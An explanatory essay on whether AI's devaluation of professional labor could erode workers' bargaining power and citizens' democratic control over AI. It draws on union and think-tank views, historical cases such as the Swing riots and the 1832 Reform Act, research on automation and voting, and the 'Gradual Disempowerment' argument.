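The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to American unions, argues that policy, rather than technology, weakened workers. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer (2024) blame slow wage growth on deliberate policy choices, such as letting the minimum wage lose value and allowing unions to decline. The Economic Policy Institute (2026) held to this view at a May 2026 event, where it said its alarm about AI was low and recommended easier union organizing, better social insurance and lower unemployment.

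The opposing view is that workers have leverage because employers need them, and that no labor law can fully replace that need. The economist Wassily Leontief gave a stark version of this argument in 1983, when he compared workers with farm horses, which lost their place once tractors made them unnecessary.

A simple bargaining model shows how the two views fit together:

pay = next best pay + share × (cost of replacing her − next best pay)

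A worker's "next best pay" is what she could earn elsewhere, and the cost of replacing her is what her employer would spend each year to get the same work done another way. She will not accept less than her next best pay, and her employer will not pay her more than the cost of replacing her. How much of the gap she gets depends on how well she can bargain. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | Next best pay | Cost of replacing her | Her share | Pay |
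|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce skill, strong union | $80,000 | $160,000 | 0.8 | $144,000 |
| Scarce skill, no union | $80,000 | $160,000 | 0.5 | $120,000 |
| AI can do most of the work, strong union | $80,000 | $100,000 | 0.8 | $96,000 |
| AI can do most of the work, no union | $80,000 | $100,000 | 0.5 | $90,000 |
| AI is also in use at other employers, no union | $60,000 | $100,000 | 0.5 | $80,000 |

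The union is worth $24,000 a year to her when her skill is scarce, but only $6,000 once AI can do most of the work. Policy can also affect the other numbers. Low unemployment and good social insurance raise what she can fall back on, and a license or a requirement to negotiate before using AI raises the cost of replacing her.

Past cases suggest that both scarce skills and strong unions can protect workers. The glass-bottle blowers had a strong union and lost most of their jobs anyway, while the New York printers won lifetime job guarantees after computers had made their skill less scarce. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates of automation's effect on American wages count against the claim that technology had little effect on them.

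The Economic Policy Institute's argument is also mainly about typical workers, whereas American programmers and financial analysts earned high pay for decades with almost no unions. The scarcity of their skills probably protected them more than organization did. If AI makes those skills plentiful, they will need organization more than before but have less leverage to build it. If AI devalues labor on an unprecedented scale, the institute proposes redistributing ownership of AI and of the businesses that profit from it, which implies that bargaining would not be enough.

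British unions argue that workers should use their leverage before it shrinks. *Workers actually have significant leverage on AI right now* (2026), from the TUC, Britain's main union federation, says that only one in six British firms is taking up AI, that employers need their staff's knowledge to reorganize work around it, and that governments want voters to accept it. The article cites Ford, which rehired veteran engineers after its AI systems failed. The TUC wants workers to demand a share of any gains as higher pay, shorter hours or better jobs. *Strike while AI is hot*, from the British think tank IPPR, proposes laws to support such demands by requiring employers to disclose their use of AI and consult their workforce about it.

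The argument is convincing where a firm has bought AI but cannot make it work without its staff. It is weaker where AI already does the job, as in much programming, and where workers have no organization to press their demands. One rehired team at Ford is weak evidence about employers in general. Slow adoption also helps mainly those who use it to secure lasting terms. The Hollywood writers' terms expire in May 2030, and what the guild can get in the next contract will depend partly on how well AI can write by then.

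## Could these losses weaken democratic control over AI?

Some economists and AI researchers fear that they could, because people whose work loses value may find it harder to make companies and governments listen to them, including on how to regulate AI.

1. Governments and companies need people's labor, taxes and cooperation, which gives citizens leverage.
2. AI lowers the value of that labor.
3. Owners of AI and government officials then need citizens less.
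4. Ignoring citizens costs them less, so the rules on AI come to reflect their own interests.

The argument is about citizens in general, and professionals are a minority. If AI replaced every lawyer and analyst, the state would still need soldiers, nurses and electricians. But professionals pay a lot of tax, write and enforce many of the rules, and build the AI systems. In the United States, the top 10 percent of tax returns by income accounted for about 72 percent of federal income tax in 2022. Experienced professionals' pay has mostly held up so far, so the argument is mainly about future losses.

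*AI's Economic Peril* (Bell and Korinek, 2023) describes a feedback loop between inequality and weak democracy. If AI makes incomes more unequal, the rich gain influence over politics, and a government under their influence does less to reduce inequality. A later summary, *AI's economic peril to democracy* (Bell and Korinek, 2024), adds that high inequality feeds corruption and populism, and that a shock such as mass displacement could speed up the loop. The loop could start while most people still have jobs, because it does not require AI to make human labor worthless.

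Acemoglu agrees about the danger but thinks the second step is avoidable. According to *Could AI Help Remake Liberal Democracy* (2026), his new book argues for AI that makes workers more productive and their labor more valuable.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) takes the argument furthest, claiming that people could permanently lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Citizens influence these institutions deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but the paper argues that the institutions' need for human workers may matter even more. A government that wants tax revenue and capable soldiers has a reason to educate people and keep them healthy, even if it holds no elections. According to the paper, people overlook this protection because they have never lived without it.

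AI could weaken a government's dependence on people in three areas. Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages. Automated surveillance and weapons could replace police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. AI could also draft and interpret laws, which officials and judges now do using their own discretion. Each change might look like an improvement at first, with less crime, less petty corruption and faster public services. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to understand the law and work out how to change it.

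Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but have little say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They expect competition to push societies toward disempowerment, because a company or country that kept people in charge would fall behind one that did not. They also write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this.

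Their paper's argument is theoretical, and no country has yet tried running its government mostly on AI. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A strong political reaction could interrupt it. Workers have lost economic value before, so past cases offer some evidence on whether people would react and whether reacting would help.

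### Strikes and unrest

A strike puts pressure on employers or governments only if somebody needs the strikers' work. In April 1893 Belgian workers held a general strike for the vote, and within days parliament granted it to all adult men, although wealthier and better-educated men received extra votes. If machines had been running the mines and factories, parliament could have waited out the strike. People can riot even when nobody needs their work, so a fall in the value of labor weakens strikes but may make riots more likely.

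Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the rich in nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to people who would tax them because they feared revolution. In their model, the poor can threaten revolution only in some years. The rich can offer them money in those years, but the poor know the payments will stop once the danger passes. Giving them the vote is a lasting commitment because they can then keep taxing the rich.

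Suppose four-fifths of the population is poor, a poor person earns $50 a year and the average income is $100. The highest workable tax is 30 percent. Sharing the proceeds equally would raise a poor person's income to $65. A revolution would destroy about half of the country's wealth but leave each poor person with $60. If people value next year's income 90 percent as much as this year's, the model gives these results, expressed as a steady yearly income:

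| Outcome | Value to a poor person |
|---|---|
| The rich share nothing | $50 |
| Payments only in threatening years, with a threat in one year out of four | $55 |
| Revolution | $60 |
| Payments only in threatening years, with a threat in four years out of five | $62 |
| The vote, with payments every year | $65 |

When the threat of revolution is rare, the poor would gain more from revolting than from temporary payments, so the rich have to extend the vote. When the threat is frequent, the poor can count on being paid in most years, so the rich can keep power. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state.

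In this model, the rich would share nothing if the poor could never threaten revolution, which fits the fear that AI could weaken democratic control. But the model assumes that nobody can take the vote away once people have it, so it explains how people gain political power, not how they lose it. The threat of revolution also depends on how well the poor can organize, which is different from what employers would pay for their work.

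The handloom weavers' protests grew as their pay fell. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to support political reform, and the authorities broke up the meeting by force. Acemoglu and Johnson connect this event, the Peterloo Massacre, to the weavers' discontent. Parliament responded with new restrictions on public meetings, and reform took another thirteen years.

Machines also contributed to the unrest that came just before reform. In 1830 farm laborers across England burned barns and broke threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had supplied up to half of a laborer's winter income, and with a machine one worker could do the work of five or ten. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) found that riots broke out in 26.1 percent of parishes known to have the machines and 13.6 percent of those without. Other differences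 between parishes could have produced this gap, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil. Heavy clay suited wheat, the only crop the early machines could thresh profitably. This comparison also suggested that the machines were an important cause of the riots.

Parishes close to manufacturing towns had fewer riots, probably because laborers there could leave for other work. If professionals behave similarly, they will protest more when AI affects law, consulting and policy analysis at once than when a displaced lawyer can easily change fields.

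These disturbances, known as the Swing riots, affected the next election. The 1831 election was in effect a vote on a bill to reform Parliament, which the Whigs supported and most Tories opposed. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) counts the riots within ten kilometers of each English constituency. Places with more riots swung toward pro-reform candidates, by enough to explain at least half of the reformers' gains since the 1830 election. The riots did not predict the 1830 result, before most of them had happened, which makes it less likely that they simply broke out where people already favored reform.

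The Reform Act of 1832 raised the electorate from 2–3 percent of the English population to 4–6 percent. The new voters had property, and the laborers who had rioted did not get the vote.

Peaceful pressure may have influenced members of Parliament more than riots did. The bill passed a crucial vote in March 1831 by 302 to 301. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize*, found that petitions and public meetings influenced members more than fear of violence did. Urban violence had some effect and rural violence had none. Most members did not live in the places they represented, which may be why the Swing riots changed voters' minds more than members'. But Aidt, Leon and colleagues, in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, report that credible threats of revolution also triggered reforms elsewhere in Europe and in Africa.

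So workers who were losing their economic value could still help change a political system, though slowly and with other people benefiting first. They also needed a government that could not suppress them completely. The army put down the Swing riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. If a government could use AI surveillance to stop unrest before it began, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, protesters would lose more than they would from a fall in wages.

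### Taxes on wages

In 2024, individual income taxes supplied about half of US federal revenue, payroll taxes about a third, and corporate income tax about a tenth. A government that relies on taxes from wages has a reason to want well-paid workers, and it needs most of them to pay their taxes without being forced.

Governments that get their money from oil have less reason to care about their citizens. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that companies and governments with income from AI would behave similarly and stop investing in people, because people would no longer bring in the money.

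*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* reports evidence for this comparison. It follows 36 countries from ten years before their peak year of oil production to twenty years after, and finds that governments became more accountable as production declined. The timing of a peak is hard to predict, so governments are unlikely to have changed course in advance. However, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found in 2011 that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one.

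Norway also shows that a government can tax or own the new source of wealth, and the tax rates might not need to be very high. Suppose workers receive 52 percent of national income and pay a quarter of it in tax, while owners of capital receive 48 percent and pay 15 percent. Revenue is then about 20 percent of national income, and workers supply 64 percent of it. If workers' share of income fell to 30 percent, raising the tax rate on capital income to 18 percent would keep revenue about the same, but workers would supply only 37 percent of it.

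Taxing capital therefore solves the government's money problem without restoring citizens' leverage as taxpayers. If a few AI companies supplied much of the revenue, the government would have to worry about their investment plans instead. Kulveit and colleagues add that the government could use its payments to control the people who live on them.

The objection from Norway applies beyond taxes, since it suggests that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background to that year's economics prize, calls institutions "almost by definition persistent", though it notes that they sometimes change. Courts, constitutions and election laws would not disappear just because wages fell, and officials who tried to ignore them would meet opposition.

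But people can lose voting rights even while their labor is still valuable. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904, after the state introduced rules such as literacy and property tests. Landowners still needed Black workers' labor, but violence and discriminatory laws had largely taken away the workers' freedom to withhold it and to organize. Without that freedom, valuable labor does not give people political leverage. The first step of the argument is therefore too simple, and laws protecting elections and free association may do more for citizens than high wages.

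### Contributors and claimants

Autor and Thompson worry about how citizens see one another. They think a democracy's legitimacy rests partly on the belief that voters both contribute to the economy and benefit from it. They note that most early democracies gave the vote only to men who owned land, and that American legislators still put punitive restrictions on working-age adults without jobs. Workers, by contrast, can claim benefits on the grounds that they have paid their share.

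Retired people seem to contradict this, because they do little paid work, yet few groups have more political power. About 75 percent of American citizens aged 65 or over voted in 2024, compared with 48 percent of those aged 18 to 24, according to the Census Bureau. In 2005, President George W. Bush proposed moving part of Social Security, the public pension system, into private accounts, but Congress never voted on the plan. The political scientist Andrea Campbell has argued that Social Security made older Americans more active in politics by giving them the income and free time to take part, as well as a benefit to defend.

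But pensioners can say they earned their benefits. Franklin Roosevelt insisted on financing Social Security through payroll taxes for this reason, so that "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program". Pensioners show that people can keep their standing after they stop working, but not how a 25-year-old who never found a professional job would gain it. A displaced lawyer of 60 would probably attract more sympathy and have more savings and political experience than a graduate who had hoped to become a lawyer.

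Autor and Thompson propose universal basic capital, which would give everyone a stake in productive assets from birth. Citizens would receive dividends as owners, without relying on politicians to renew a cash benefit every year. The shares would need to carry voting rights and be hard to sell early, or control would soon return to a few rich buyers. Even if governments started now with newborns and people born in recent years, ownership would take decades to spread.

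### Staff who refuse

Governments and AI companies also depend on skilled people who can refuse orders. In February 2025 Danielle Sassoon, the acting chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, resigned after refusing an order to drop corruption charges against the mayor of New York, and several other prosecutors resigned too. The Justice Department found other lawyers to sign the request to dismiss the case, but the resignations had drawn attention to it. The judge dismissed the case permanently, which stopped the department from using the threat of reviving the charges to pressure the mayor. That same month, 21 technologists left a federal technology office together because they would not help to dismantle public services, but the government carried on without them.

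Google's staff had more success in 2018. Several thousand signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. But other companies took over the work, and Google dropped the promise in 2025.

In February 2026 the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to remove contract terms that barred using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their own companies to keep the same limits. The government told its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI then reached an agreement with the department, which OpenAI said contained similar limits.

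Workers' refusal is more effective when many refuse at once and their employer can't quickly replace them. AI could remove that advantage. If one engineer directing AI agents can do the work of twenty, a company needs the consent of far fewer people. Prosecutors and government technologists could lose leverage in the same way if AI could prepare cases or rewrite official databases.

However, staff leverage is not the same as democratic control. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees used their leverage to defeat one of the few formal checks on the company, a nonprofit board whose duty was to the organization's mission and not to investors. After the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them with company shares at stake. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

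Employees help democratic control over AI most when they tell regulators and the public what their company is doing. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, asked for a right to warn the public about serious risks without retaliation. A California law passed in 2025 protects some employees of large AI developers who report such risks. The law is useful only if companies still have employees who understand the systems. If AI did most of the research, few people might know enough to report a problem.

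### Capital and lobbying

Owners of AI could gain influence over the rules that govern it even if citizens kept all their rights. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a political science paper, argues that AI’s computing needs have concentrated capital and given technology companies a stronger interest in regulatory capture, or getting regulators to serve the industry they oversee. A company that has spent billions on data centers loses more from a strict rule than one that can easily move its money elsewhere.

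The AI industry has begun to spend heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favor lighter regulation. Matching that would take 1.25 million donations of $100. Professionals such as lawyers and doctors are among the more active political donors, so a fall in their incomes would reduce one possible source of opposing money. But AI companies do not all want the same rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports more regulation.

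Governments may also have their own reasons to want the industry to grow. A policy brief in the DAIR Institute's *Research & Policy Primers* finds that the US government is intervening in markets to an extraordinary degree to support the AI sector. Officials who see AI as a source of growth and military strength may resist strict rules even if no one lobbies them.

Companies have had mixed success in recent contests over AI regulation. Colorado passed a law on AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. Ramamurti reports in *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI* that business groups opposed the law, a court blocked it before it took effect, and the state began to consider a lighter version. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure, popular with many technology companies, that would have discouraged states from regulating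 AI for years. The industry clearly has not gotten everything it wants, despite its money, and these contests took place while most professionals still had their jobs.

Bell and Korinek propose public financing of election campaigns, limits on movement between government and industry jobs, and stronger antitrust enforcement. These measures would restrict the owners' influence directly, whatever happened to wages.

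### How voters have responded to automation

Professionals can vote, donate and organize far more easily than the weavers could, so their losses might lead to regulation sooner. Research on how people vote after automation gives this idea only limited support, partly because most of it concerns factory robots.

Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found that Donald Trump gained more support in 2016 in parts of the United States with more industrial robots. By their estimate, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if the use of robots had not grown in the years before the election. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied individual voters in 13 western European countries from 1999 to 2015. They estimated each person's exposure to robots from the jobs that similar people had held before robots spread, because workers may already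 have left jobs that were automated. People with greater exposure were more likely to support radical right parties.

Losing status may affect voters as much as losing money. In surveys from 20 rich democracies, Noam Gidron and Peter Hall found that people who placed themselves lower in society were more likely to support right-wing populist parties. Thomas Kurer studied workers in routine jobs and concluded that a sense of falling behind other people mattered more than actual hardship. These findings suggest that if clients and employers stopped respecting professionals' judgment, professionals could react politically even before their pay fell.

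These studies measure which party people chose, not whether they wanted automation regulated. Voters who lose out to robots may vote for a politician who blames trade or immigration. Trump campaigned mainly on those subjects in 2016, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Anger about automation can therefore help elect a government that opposes regulating it.

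Educated workers may also react differently from factory workers. Aina Gallego, Kurer and Nikolas Schöll found that digital technology had raised the pay of better-educated British workers and made them more likely to vote, and to vote Conservative. Nobody knows whether the same people would turn to populists or unions, or demand regulation, if technology began to lower their pay.

Experiments suggest that warnings alone do little to change people's policy views. In a study published in 2019, Baobao Zhang told Americans that automation threatened many jobs. They became more worried about job losses, but their views on income redistribution, trade and immigration did not change. People who actually lose a job to AI may respond more strongly than people warned of a future threat.

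Surveys about AI itself show wide support for regulation. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 64 percent of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, and that 58 percent worried the government would not regulate it enough. In a Gallup survey that year, 80 percent preferred rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed. But it is easy to support regulation in a survey, and these answers do not show that people will change their vote. Ramamurti, a former White House economic adviser, cites polling in which AI was still among the lower-ranked concerns but was rising faster than any other issue.

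*AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* finds that many people fear AI will take their jobs, while a majority seem optimistic about its overall impact. It also finds that responses vary with age and with how the survey frames the subject. It suggests that opinion may be unsettled because forecasts disagree about which jobs are at risk.

Fear of job losses could also discourage people from taking part in politics. In a 2026 study, Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs analyzed a survey of about 37,000 people in 38 European countries and found that those who thought AI would destroy more jobs than it created were less satisfied with democracy. In their experiments in Britain and the United States, people who read that AI would mainly replace workers trusted democracy less and were less willing to engage in politics about the technology. If that reaction is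 common, professionals' losses could weaken the pressure for regulation even before they lose their leverage.

### Protecting an occupation and controlling AI

A rule requiring a lawyer to approve every AI-written contract protects lawyers' jobs, but it gives the public no say over whether a company may release a dangerous model or sell one for mass surveillance. Public control of AI means having general rules on such questions and people who can enforce them. A single law can both protect jobs and give the public control, such as one requiring a doctor to confirm an AI diagnosis, but these goals are often separate.

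Ramamurti expects that some workers would accept more AI in return for higher pay or a four-day week, and notes that Norwegian unions have supported automation in exchange for guarantees on training, wages or new jobs. Such agreements can benefit the workers while giving no one else a say over AI. The same is true of most of the gains professionals have won through contracts and licenses.

Some professionals have supported broader rules on AI. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, backed a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic risks. The actors had already fought over AI in their own contracts, so a threat to their work may have drawn them into the wider debate. The governor vetoed the bill. A narrower law followed in 2025, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents,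 and protects employees who raise concerns. Nobody has shown that the actors' support for the first bill led to this law.

People whose jobs are not at risk also demand control over AI. Ramamurti describes a flurry of American proposals on data centers, including bans and protections for local energy prices, but relatively few proposals to give workers more power over AI. Residents worried about their electricity bills can put pressure on local politicians whether or not they have a valuable profession.

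After 1832, Britain also made progress on one of these goals without the other. The reformed Parliament's Factory Act of 1833 gave the public some control over factories but did nothing to restore the handloom weavers' pay.

The evidence does not settle whether professionals' losses would strengthen or weaken public control of AI. Studies of robots look at which parties people vote for, union contracts cover particular jobs, and opinion polls show that people want regulation but not who would fight for it. Professionals probably have the most influence when they have begun to fear for their work but their employers still need them. The Yorkshire croppers passed through that stage before most of them could vote. American and European professionals are entering it now and can vote, but junior staff, who face the largest losses so far, have the least money and influence.
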